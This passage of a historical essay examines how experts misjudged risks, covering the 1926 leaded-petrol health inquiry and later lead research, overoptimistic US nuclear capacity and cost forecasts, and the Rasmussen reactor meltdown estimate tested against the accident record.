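Ethyl had suspended sales, and the conference asked for a committee of seven experts to report by January if possible. Their investigation, published in the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), covered 252 men: 134 who drove on leaded petrol or handled it at work, 57 who did the same with ordinary petrol, and 61 who worked in factories with a known lead hazard. Doctors checked them for weak muscles, lead in the faeces, and speckled red blood cells (stippling), which lead can cause.

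The investigators did no follow-up. Because of the deadline, they chose men who had already used the fuel, all for less than three years. They found slight storage of lead but no clear poisoning from the petrol. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for banning the fuel, provided that states regulated it.

A study of this size could easily miss a rare illness. If leaded petrol had made 1 in 1,000 users ill within that time, there would have been an 87% chance that none of the 134 men fell ill (0.999¹³⁴ ≈ 0.87). At 1 in 100, the chance would still have been 26%. The men probably took in more lead from petrol than most people did in 1925, which made the result somewhat more reassuring. But the sample included no women or children, and the study could not detect harm that took longer to appear.

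The committee knew this and warned that wider use might create a greater hazard and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease. It urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General. A second conference, which Hamilton attended, adopted the report unanimously.

The estimate of how much lead the public would breathe was even weaker. According to Kovarik, it depended on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead was missing from the exhaust and was assumed to have stayed in the engine. An engine cannot store lead indefinitely, and independent studies in the 1960s found far more lead in the air.

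### How Kehoe argued that lead was safe

The government did not carry out the research. Robert Kehoe, a young pathologist at the University of Cincinnati who became Ethyl's medical director, wrote in 1928 that such extensive studies should continue at the industry's expense. He went on to direct the university's Kettering Laboratory, which Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors had paid to set up. Kovarik divides his case into four claims:

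1. People have always absorbed lead from food and water, so some lead in the body is natural.
2. The body can cope with lead, because it excretes about as much as it takes in.
3. Below a certain level, lead does no harm.
4. The public's exposure is far below that level.

Kehoe tested how the body handles lead by having volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts for months or years. He used the results to set the danger level at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. But he was looking for illness that a doctor could detect in a physical examination. Nobody had tested whether smaller amounts did subtler damage, and nearly all research on lead poisoning before the 1970s concerned adults.

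Kehoe had not properly tested whether lead in the body was natural either. He first compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same Dayton plant, who were also breathing it. When critics objected, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead there too. But as Needleman (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, the villagers ate from pottery that contained lead. Even if Kehoe had found a natural level, that would not have shown the level was harmless.

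The claim about public exposure was true by Kehoe's own standard. In the mid-1970s the average American child under six had 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, far below the supposed safe level of 60. The reassurance failed because that level was too high. Researchers now find damage to children at 5 micrograms and even lower.

Officials forgot the committee's caveats. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising Ethyl petrol, which it described as "entirely safe" to the health of motorists and the public.

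### Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, began studying lead pollution while using lead isotopes to measure the age of the Earth. Lead from the air, the water and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals, then measured lead in Greenland ice, deep-sea tuna and ancient mummies. His work showed that modern people carried at least 100 times as much lead as their ancestors had before metalworking. Kehoe had mistaken typical modern levels for natural ones because his comparison groups, and probably his laboratory, were contaminated.

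Patterson published his argument in 1965. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that other scientists could demolish it. At a Senate hearing in 1966, the Surgeon General said that low doses might harm children and pregnant women. Kehoe still saw no danger, though he conceded that few people would be as certain as he was.

Patterson's measurements showed that the lead was unnatural, but they could not show how much harm it did. He later argued that it probably damaged cells, but Needleman, who admired him, calls that argument "semi-scientific".

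Patterson also suffered professionally for his views. In a 1992 letter to Needleman, he said that Ethyl representatives had offered him research money for favourable results, and that after he refused, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. He added that some of his university's trustees had tried to have him dismissed. The letter is his own account, so it is not independent evidence of why the contracts ended. Money from other funders allowed him to continue his research.

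There is clearer evidence that Patterson was excluded from official advisory work. In 1970 the National Academy of Sciences left him off its new panel on lead in the air, while Kehoe served as a consultant and a DuPont scientist drafted the section on adult health. The panel's 1972 report found no evidence of harm at low levels. Patterson joined the academy's next panel, which published his dissent as a separate chapter of its 1980 report.

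### Needleman's study of children

Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, looked for the subtler harm. Blood mainly shows recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years, so he collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren. For his 1979 study, he gave intelligence tests to 58 children with high levels of lead in their teeth and 100 with low levels. The high-lead group scored about five IQ points lower, even after he allowed for social background and other differences. The higher the children's lead levels were, the more problems their teachers reported in class.

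Industry representatives called a five-point difference in IQ insignificant. It may be for one child, but if a whole population with an average IQ of 100 lost five points, the share below 70 would roughly double, from 2.3% to 4.8%, and the share above 130 would fall by more than half. However, a comparison like Needleman's cannot rule out every other cause, so it mattered whether other researchers would get the same result.

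In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data. Advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) eventually dismissed the charge. The National Institutes of Health opened an inquiry in 1991, after a law firm that represented Ethyl suggested it. Kovarik, who sides with the industry's critics, reports that the inquiry vindicated Needleman's methods and conclusions. Researchers in other countries obtained similar results, which is stronger evidence for his conclusions than the inquiry.

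### The end of leaded petrol

The phase-out began before Needleman published. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led carmakers to fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases but stop working if the fuel contains lead. The EPA also wanted to limit lead in petrol on health grounds. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* describes how the agency struggled to find scientists who would publicly support the limit it proposed in 1972. Ethyl sued, but in 1976 an appeal court held that the agency could act without proof of actual harm.

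Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. By 1996, the average for young children had fallen from 16.5 to 3.6 micrograms per decilitre. Part of the decline came from manufacturers also removing lead from paint and food cans.

Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 review, attributes lost IQ, heart disease and millions of premature deaths worldwide to the fuel, and states that no level of lead is safe.

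### What people could see in 1926

Several warning signs were public by January 1926. The committee relied on one short study and said so. Its members included no specialist in children's health, although doctors already knew that lead paint poisoned children. Haven Emerson, a professor of public health, had objected at the 1925 conference that counting deaths would miss people whom lead had disabled. Unless Congress paid for the follow-up, nobody independent would check the committee's conclusion against what happened next.

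Conflicts of interest are a harder warning sign to apply. Kehoe's research had one, since the industry openly funded it, and Henderson and Hamilton both objected to General Motors' funding of the Bureau of Mines study. But public money paid for the 1926 investigation, and its committee consisted of university professors and a state health official. Anyone who checked only for conflicts of interest would probably have trusted the investigation.

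Other signs were hidden. Few people knew about Hayhurst's consultancy, and Ethyl's right to approve the bureau's papers was recorded in government files that historians later opened. According to Needleman and Gee, Henderson lost contracts with the Bureau of Mines and Standard Oil after he criticised the research, so dissenters already risked losing work. The official claim of complete safety and Patterson's troubles came later.

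Nobody in 1926 could have measured the effect on children's intelligence. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* notes that the ability to measure very small amounts of lead became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. But the committee had already warned that its study could not rule out slow harm, and officials could have acted on that warning.

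## Forecasts of how fast and how cheaply nuclear power would grow

The Public Health Service had no legal power over leaded petrol, but nuclear power in the United States had a regulator from the start. That agency also had to make the industry succeed. In the early 1970s, it forecast about twelve times as much nuclear capacity by 2000 as the country actually had that year. Here, the experts overestimated a benefit rather than misjudging a hazard, and their error is easier to measure because reactors are easy to count.

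### An agency that promoted, regulated and forecast

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. The AEC received a monopoly over nuclear materials and responsibility for both weapons and civilian power, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. A second law, in 1954, let private companies own reactors and required the AEC to both develop and regulate the industry. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) reports that the AEC helped pay for a series of small reactors between 1955 and 1961. A company needed one AEC licence to build a reactor and another to run it.

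The commission had its own forecasting branch, so it was predicting the growth of an industry it had a duty to promote. In 1975 the government split the commission into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which took over development.

### "Too cheap to meter"

In the best-known forecast, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told a meeting of science writers in 1954 that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted an end to great famines and a much longer human lifespan. He had warned that a serious government body should not make predictions, and said he was offering these as a private person.

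Strauss was speaking for himself, and he probably meant fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, which all commercial reactors use. Defenders of the industry say he meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, on which the AEC had a secret programme. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, examines this claim in the agency's *Too Cheap to Meter* and finds no support for it in Strauss's papers. A few days after the speech, radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, and he replied that such cheap power might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

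Electricity companies disliked the phrase. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, customers would have to pay for the power station and the wires. Montgomery and Quirk write that industry and government generally agreed in the early 1960s that nuclear power would not compete with coal and oil until the 1970s. Strauss's remark is therefore poor evidence of what experts believed, and the official forecasts are much better.

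### The forecasts and the outcomes

Forecasters state nuclear capacity in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large reactor. The table compares American forecasts with those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose purposes include promoting nuclear power, and of the PEON commission, which advised the French government. The outcome listed for 1980 is the capacity at the start of 1979, and the world outcome listed for 2000 is the capacity in 2002.

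| Issued | Forecaster | Forecast for | Gigawatts expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | AEC | United States, 1980 | 40 | about 50 |
| 1964 | AEC | United States, 1980 | 60–90 | about 50 |
| 1967 | AEC | United States, 1980 | 120–170 | about 50 |
| 1972 | AEC | United States, 2000 | 825–1,500 | 98 |
| 1974 | AEC | United States, 2000 | 850–1,400 | 98 |
| 1975 | ERDA | United States, 2000 | 625 (low case) | 98 |
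| 1979 | US government | United States, 2000 | 340 | 98 |
| 1975 | IAEA | World, 2000 | 3,600 | about 360 |
| 1980 | IAEA | World, 2000 | 1,030–1,650 | about 360 |
| Late 1970s | PEON | France, 2000 | 158 | about 64 |

The oldest forecast, made by the AEC in 1962, was the most accurate. The AEC expected 5 gigawatts by 1970, which was almost exactly right, and 40 by 1980, which was somewhat too low. Then reactor orders surged, and the commission raised its forecast for 1980 three times in five years. The magazine Resources noted in its review of 1967 that the top of each old range tended to become the bottom of the next one.

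Critics usually quote a forecast that the United States would have 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences attributes it to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy. But the EIA did not exist until 1977, and official forecasts had fallen by then. The figure almost certainly came from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), because it is near the middle of the range that Gielecki and Hewlett report from the AEC's 1972 forecast. The AEC's forecasting branch published *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (1972) in December of that year, and its planning office updated it in *Nuclear power growth, 1974-2000* (1974).

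Later American forecasts fell quickly. According to ORNL, the government laboratory at Oak Ridge, in 1975 ERDA cut the AEC's low case for 2000 from 850 gigawatts to 625. According to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, the government expected 340 gigawatts just before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. The accident therefore cannot explain most of the decline.

The world forecast of 3,600 gigawatts, made by two IAEA staff members, Goodman and Krymm, in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, was ten times too high. They also gave a hypothetical maximum of 5,300 gigawatts. They knew such numbers were unreliable, and wrote that the outlook for nuclear power had depended on "the optimism of the forecaster" and on when the forecast was made. France came closest to its plans. Global Chance's *Nuclear Power*, a critical history by a group of French energy experts,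 reports that the state electricity company cancelled none of its orders, which left the country with more nuclear capacity than it needed.

### Demand that did not grow as expected

Forecasters first had to predict electricity demand. Goodman and Krymm describe a "firm belief" before 1973 that electricity use in industrial countries would keep growing by 7–8% a year for the rest of the century. At 7% a year, demand would be 5.4 times as high after 25 years, compared with only 1.9 times as high at 2.5%, which is close to the US growth rate after 1975.

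The effect on the number of new power stations is even larger. A country that starts with 100 gigawatts of power stations and never closes one must add about 440 gigawatts in the first case and only 85 in the second. A forecaster who expected reactors to make up a fixed share of new capacity would predict about five times too many reactors just by overestimating demand. That accounts for a large part of the American error, but reactors also made up a smaller share of new capacity than the AEC expected.

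PEON made the same mistake. Its 1973 report, which preceded France's large building programme, forecast that the country would use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but actual use was about 430. By the late 1970s demand was clearly growing more slowly, yet in 1979 PEON still expected at least 400 terawatt-hours in 1985, when actual use was 303.

The oil crisis also misled forecasters. After the price of crude oil quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, Goodman and Krymm calculated that a reactor's savings on fuel would repay its extra building cost within three or four years. But higher energy prices and a recession also slowed the growth of demand, and utilities found it hard to finance new plants. The trade magazine *Electrical World* estimated that in 1974 alone, utilities and builders delayed 36% of the American reactors under construction.

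Almost everyone who forecast energy use made this kind of error. In a comparison of 1970s models reproduced by the American Academy, nearly all greatly overestimated American energy use in 2000. Only Amory Lovins, an advocate of renewable energy, came close. He designed his scenario to show that a future powered by renewables was possible, not to predict what would happen, so he may have been partly lucky.

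### Reactors sold below cost

In December 1963, General Electric agreed to build a reactor at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $132 per kilowatt of capacity, with no government subsidy. Coal plants cost $110 to $160 per kilowatt and burned more expensive fuel. Oyster Creek was the first reactor that a utility chose on cost alone. The industry called the deal a turnkey contract because the builder took on the whole job and handed over a finished plant.

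General Electric and its rival Westinghouse had contracts for 13 such reactors by mid-1966. The utilities paid about $1.25 billion for them. A later AEC study put the true cost at $2.33 billion, nearly twice as much. Montgomery and Quirk call these cost figures educated guesses but have little doubt that the makers lost a great deal of money.

General Electric stopped offering turnkey contracts in June 1966. American utilities nevertheless ordered 21 reactors that year and 31 the next, most of them without a fixed price. The utilities seem to have based their cost estimates on the turnkey prices, even though those had been an introductory offer.

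Montgomery and Quirk doubt the common account that the makers deliberately sold the first plants at a loss to attract customers. Westinghouse blamed its overruns on stricter licensing and on labour costs, which rose by 30% a year from 1967. Both changes came after the turnkey offers had ended. The makers probably expected some losses, but there is no sign that they foresaw how large the losses would be.

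The utilities also had their own reasons to buy reactors. Reactors protected them against a rise in the price of coal. Regulators let them earn a return on the capital they invested and pass higher costs on to customers, so they had less reason than most buyers to question optimistic cost estimates.

### What the plants cost

Utilities expected larger reactors to cost less per kilowatt, as larger coal plants had. The typical new order grew from about 600 megawatts in the mid-1960s to 1,000 or more a decade later, but the cost per kilowatt went up. Montgomery and Quirk compared the first estimates for American plants with the average cost of those finished by January 1977.

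| Year ordered | First estimate, dollars per kilowatt | Average cost of finished plants | Cost as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 120 | 240 | 2.0 |
| 1966 | 125 | 240 | 1.9 |
| 1967 | 150 | 365 | 2.4 |
| 1968 | 155 | 460 | 3.0 |

Inflation accounts for some of the difference. Prices in general rose by 62% between 1968 and 1976. Even if the whole cost of the 1968 plants is adjusted for that rise, they cost about 1.8 times the first estimate. The table leaves out the plants that were still unfinished, which their owners expected to cost more.

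The AEC's first cost study, which it commissioned in 1968, arrived at $135 per kilowatt by assuming no inflation and an unrealistically low interest rate. The commission raised its estimate to $250 in 1969 and $350 in 1971. Although the AEC promoted nuclear power, both later estimates were higher than those made at the time by the utilities that were buying it.

Researchers disagreed about why costs rose. A 1974 study by Irvin Bupp mainly blamed opponents who challenged reactors during licensing. Montgomery and Quirk partly accept this for the years after 1970, when new safety and environmental rules added to costs. For the years before, they blame a shortage of equipment, skilled labour and licensing staff. Even among builders who met no opposition, the average wait for a construction permit rose from about 9 months for those who applied in 1966 to 28 months for those who applied in 1970,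 so opponents could not have caused all of the delay.

*Nuclear Power Development*, a 1980 IAEA article by Krymm and Charpentier, claimed that economics could not explain the fall in orders after 1974 and blamed "human and political factors". This is hard to accept for the United States, where reactors that opened in 1973 and 1974 had cost roughly 50% more per kilowatt to build than new coal plants, and later ones cost far more. Nuclear plants' cheaper fuel offset some of the difference, but a utility could reasonably have preferred coal.

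### How wide the ranges should have been

The outcome in 2000 was far below the AEC's forecast range. *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) examines how common such misses are, using the EIA's forecasts for 1990 that were issued in 1983, 1985 and 1987. Each set gave a low, a high and a reference value for about 180 sectors that produced or used energy.

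The researchers assumed that a range was meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time, and measured each error in half-ranges (half the distance between the low and high values). If errors followed a normal distribution (bell curve), about 0.3% of outcomes would be more than three half-ranges from the reference value. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) gives a curve that fits the data much better and implies that about 37% would be that far off. The true figure is probably higher, because the analysis left out the most extreme quarter of the errors. Forecasts made closer to 1990 were somewhat more accurate, but their ranges were narrower, so errors that were large relative to the range were about as common.

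The EIA never said how likely the outcome was to fall within its range. *Empirical Prediction Intervals Improve Energy Forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2016) acknowledges this but still tests the ranges as a guide to uncertainty. For all 18 quantities studied, a bell curve based on the size of past errors described the uncertainty better than the agency's scenarios did. For 10 of the 18, assuming no change gave a better forecast than the agency's reference case.

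In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, Shlyakhter (1994) recommends widening a forecast's stated range by a factor based on past errors. By his curve for energy forecasts, a range would need to be about 3.4 times as wide to contain the outcome 68% of the time. Widening the AEC's 1972 forecast of 825–1,500 gigawatts by that factor gives roughly 15–2,300. This range includes the actual figure of 98 but is too wide to help anyone decide how many reactors to order. It may still be too narrow, because the curve comes from forecasts only three to seven years ahead and the AEC was forecasting 28 years ahead.

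The famous energy forecasts were too high, but lowering every forecast would probably not make them more accurate. Shlyakhter found errors about equally often in both directions, and Kaack and colleagues found that correcting for past bias usually made forecasts worse. Total energy use in the United States is an exception. The EIA's *AEO Retrospective 2025* (2026) reports that actual use has been nearly flat since the mid-2000s and lower than the agency projected.

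### Forecasts that were too low

By the 1990s, forecasters had become too pessimistic about nuclear power. The trade magazine NEI (2005) reported that the EIA's forecasts of world nuclear capacity for 2000 were consistently too low, even the one issued in 1999. In 2000, the EIA forecast about 303 gigawatts for 2020. It raised that forecast in each of the next five years, reaching 411 gigawatts in 2005. Actual capacity in 2020 was about 390 gigawatts, so the forecast made in 2000 was more than a fifth too low.

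The agency had assumed that owners would close old reactors at the end of their planned lives and build few new ones, but many owners got permission to run the old ones longer. NEI said that people who knew the industry had expected this for years. Later forecasters had projected a slump far into the future, much as those in the early 1970s had projected a boom.

### Who doubted the boom

Some people doubted the prices by 1967. *Resources* reported a long-standing suspicion that manufacturers were quoting less than their own costs. General Electric partly confirmed this in its annual report, admitting that earlier commitments "made to win customer acceptance" were still affecting its earnings. The president of the National Coal Association, who had an obvious interest in the matter, correctly argued from the same passage that coal was more competitive than the turnkey prices implied.

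The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, gave a more neutral warning. In 1966 it calculated that electricity from a new reactor would cost 2.40 mills per kilowatt-hour (a mill is a tenth of a cent), compared with 2.90 for coal. A year later it reported that the nuclear cost had risen by 15% and that the choice between nuclear and coal was "about a standoff". It ordered one plant of each type. *Resources* concluded that the future of nuclear power might be less assured than the recent trend suggested.

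Several warning signs were visible. The forecasts relied heavily on one kind of evidence, past growth, and the early cost estimates relied on the turnkey prices. The AEC, the IAEA and the manufacturers all had an interest in optimistic forecasts. That interest doesn't fully explain the optimism, because after 1969 the utilities, which were ordering the plants, were even more optimistic about costs than the AEC.

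The lack of feedback was probably more important. At the end of 1967 the United States had only nine working power reactors, with a combined capacity of about one gigawatt, and a large plant ordered then would take six years or more to finish. Utilities did not begin to raise their cost estimates sharply until about 1972, as the real costs of finished plants became known, and by then they had ordered 119 reactors in seven years.

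## Estimates of how likely a reactor meltdown was

Estimates of how often a reactor would melt down were much harder to check than forecasts of capacity, because no reactor of the type American utilities were buying had melted down by the early 1970s. In 1975 the official estimate was one meltdown in about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The true rate has probably been a few times higher, although there have been too few accidents to be sure.

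A reactor's fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive fragments in it keep decaying. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and releases radioactive material. The harm to people outside depends largely on how well the containment building around the reactor holds.

### The first estimates

In 1957 Congress was considering a law to compensate the public for reactor accidents, and it asked the Atomic Energy Commission how bad an accident could be. The Commission replied with *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740). Analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory assumed that a reactor suddenly lost its coolant and that both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. Their worst case was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's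 *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

Analysts could not calculate how likely a reactor meltdown was. The AEC polled experts, who suggested a chance of about one in a million per reactor-year, but it admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. The AEC spent the next 15 years trying to find one (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

In 1964 Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update. The worst case rose to about 45,000 deaths, only because reactors had become larger. A contractor studied the few operating records available and could say only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 reactor-years, which would allow two a year with 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which mixed judgement with failure data, fell between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The two estimates differed by a factor of at least 200,000,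 and the regulatory staff considered them useless. The AEC withheld the update until 1973, when a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue.

Manufacturers' estimates were no better. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities".

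### How the Reactor Safety Study worked

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to produce a better estimate of how likely a meltdown was. About 60 people worked on it for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. By the time they finished, the government had split up the AEC, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published their report as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report.

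Nobody could measure the meltdown rate directly, so Rasmussen's team broke a meltdown into smaller failures whose rates they could estimate. They drew fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes, and event trees, which trace a mishap forward to its possible outcomes.

The study illustrates a fault tree with the electricity supply to a reactor's safety systems. The systems need alternating current for power and direct current for the controls, so they fail if either is missing. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing at least one is about 2 in 1,000. Alternating current can come from the public grid or the plant's diesel generators, so it fails only if both do. If, for example, the grid is down 1 time in 50, the diesels fail 1 time in 20, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000.

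That result can go into an event tree. Suppose a large cooling pipe breaks once every 1,000 reactor-years, and the emergency pumps fail 1 time in 1,000 even when they have electricity.

| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Chance per reactor-year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and pumps both work | 0.001 × 0.998 × 0.999 | about 1 in 1,000 | Core stays cool |
| Electricity works, pumps fail | 0.001 × 0.998 × 0.001 | about 1 in a million | Core melts |
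| Electricity fails | 0.001 × 0.002 | 2 in a million | Core melts |

In this example, the core melts about 3 times per million reactor-years. The real trees had thousands of paths, including some that began with small leaks or a loss of outside power.

Rasmussen's team needed a failure rate for every pump, valve and switch, and error rates for operators and maintenance crews. A few hundred reactor-years of experience did not provide enough data, so they used records from chemical works and fossil-fuel power stations. They gave most of these rates a range whose top was 10 or 100 times its bottom, and calculated by computer how uncertain the combined result was.

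The Reactor Safety Study analysed only two plants in detail: Surry in Virginia, a pressurised water reactor, and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, a boiling water reactor. It then applied the results to the 100 plants expected by about 1980. It argued that this would overstate the risk, since newer plants had to meet stricter rules.

### The result

The team estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, a much higher rate than the AEC had expected. In May 1973, before doing much of the fault-tree work, Rasmussen had given the commissioners a rough figure of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health consequences. The detailed work produced a meltdown rate about 50 times as high. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year, or about 14% over 30 years.

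Rasmussen's team expected the most likely meltdown to kill nobody outside the plant and to do less than $1 million of damage there. They put the chance of an accident that quickly killed 1,000 or more people at one in 100 million per reactor-year. For 100 reactors, that came to one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing 1,000 people in an American city.

The executive summary led with comparisons between nuclear and other risks, and said that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to cause large numbers of deaths. Airline crashes and fires had happened often enough to count, but the nuclear figures came from a model. The summary gave the uncertainty in the accident probabilities, a factor of five either way, only in notes beneath its graphs.

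### How a shared cause defeats the arithmetic

Multiplying probabilities works only if the failures are independent. Suppose that half the time, whatever cuts off the grid also disables the diesel generators. The chance of losing both is then 1/50 × 1/2, or 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. In the example above, the meltdown rate rises from 3 in a million to 12 in a million, even though every pump and generator is as reliable as before. Something similar happened at Fukushima in 2011, when an earthquake cut the power lines and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the generators.

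Rasmussen's team knew about the problem and called it the most uncertain part of their work. They looked for equipment that several systems shared, tests that took several components out of service at once, and mistakes that one operator could repeat. They found that in many systems, human and maintenance errors contributed more to the chance of failure than broken hardware.

In March 1975, after the draft was released, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables that served several safety systems. The draft had no estimate of the risk from large electrical fires. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), the team added such fires to the final version and found that they made no significant difference. The overall estimate fell slightly, from 6 to 5 meltdowns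 in 100,000 reactor-years, after the team corrected some small errors.

People can also rescue a plant, as the operators at Browns Ferry did by improvising a way to cool the reactor. The study gave little credit for this, which would tend to make its estimate too high. But it may also have missed some possible accidents altogether, which would tend to make the estimate too low. According to *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), American plants' own risk models failed to include 30% of the significant near misses that occurred between 2000 and 2010.

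### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Congressman Morris Udall thought that the industry and its regulator were relying too heavily on the study, and in 1977 his complaints led the NRC to appoint a review group. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired the group, which included both critics and defenders of the study.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's meltdown estimate was too high or too low, but they were sure that its uncertainties were "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying failures that share a cause. They were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little risk as the study claimed. They also called the study's executive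 summary a poor description of the full report.

They still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use it to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience could prove. His doubt applies to any calculated rate far below what the operating record can test.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the findings. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement withdrawing any past endorsement of the executive summary. The NRC, which had called the study "soundly based and impressive" in 1975, also said that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report the following week, Lewis said that people knew less than they had thought about how safe nuclear power was, but he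 did not think it was less safe than they had believed.

Ten weeks after the withdrawal, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Plants had traditionally been designed to survive the sudden break of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. Lewis's group had complained that the NRC was not acting on this finding. The accident revived the method within the NRC, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*.

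Three Mile Island fit the study's account of how meltdowns start better than it fit the estimated rate. By 1978, American utilities had run large reactors for only about 300 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 1.5%.

### Testing the number against the record

A longer operating record gives a fairer test of these estimates. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) count 14,766 reactor-years worldwide up to the end of 2011, including 3,731 in the United States. If the number of reactors has stayed roughly constant since then, the totals at the end of 2026 are about 21,000 worldwide and 5,200 in the United States.

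If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k accidents is then λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, where λ is the expected number. At a rate of one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number over 21,000 reactor-years is 1.05. Subtracting the chances of zero, one and two accidents from 1 gives a 9% chance of three or more.

| What counts | Events | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least that many | Observed rate |
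|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accidents: Three Mile Island | 1 | 0.26 | 23% | 1 in 5,200 |
| World accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1.05 | 9% | 1 in 7,000 |
| World accidents, adding Dumfries in Scotland (1967) | 4 | 1.05 | 2% | 1 in 5,250 |
| Melted cores: three at Fukushima, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl | 5 | 1.05 | 0.4% | 1 in 4,200 |

The American record is compatible with the 1975 estimate. The three accidents worldwide make the estimate look somewhat too low, and the five melted cores make it look much too low. But the 0.4% is misleading, because the formula assumes independent events and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Counting accidents is the better test, though it obscures a weakness in the estimate. Rasmussen's team analysed reactors one at a time, but several reactors on one site can fail together.

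The result also depends on which accidents are counted. The study covered only American water-cooled designs, so Chernobyl, a very different Soviet reactor, should be left out. That leaves two accidents, and the chance of at least two is no more than 28%. The Fukushima reactors should be counted because they were General Electric designs similar to those at Peach Bottom. Dumfries should probably be left out. Wheatley and colleagues exclude accidents that melted less than 1% of a core, and anyone who included Dumfries would also have to consider two small meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France.

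Rose and Sweeting include the accident at Dumfries and estimate one accident in 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. They calculated this because of Fukushima and ended the count in the year it happened, which pushes the rate up. If the same four accidents are counted over the reactor-years up to 2026, the rate falls to one in 5,250. For the three large accidents alone, it is one in 7,000, with an interval from about one in 2,400 to one in 34,000, which includes the 1975 figure.

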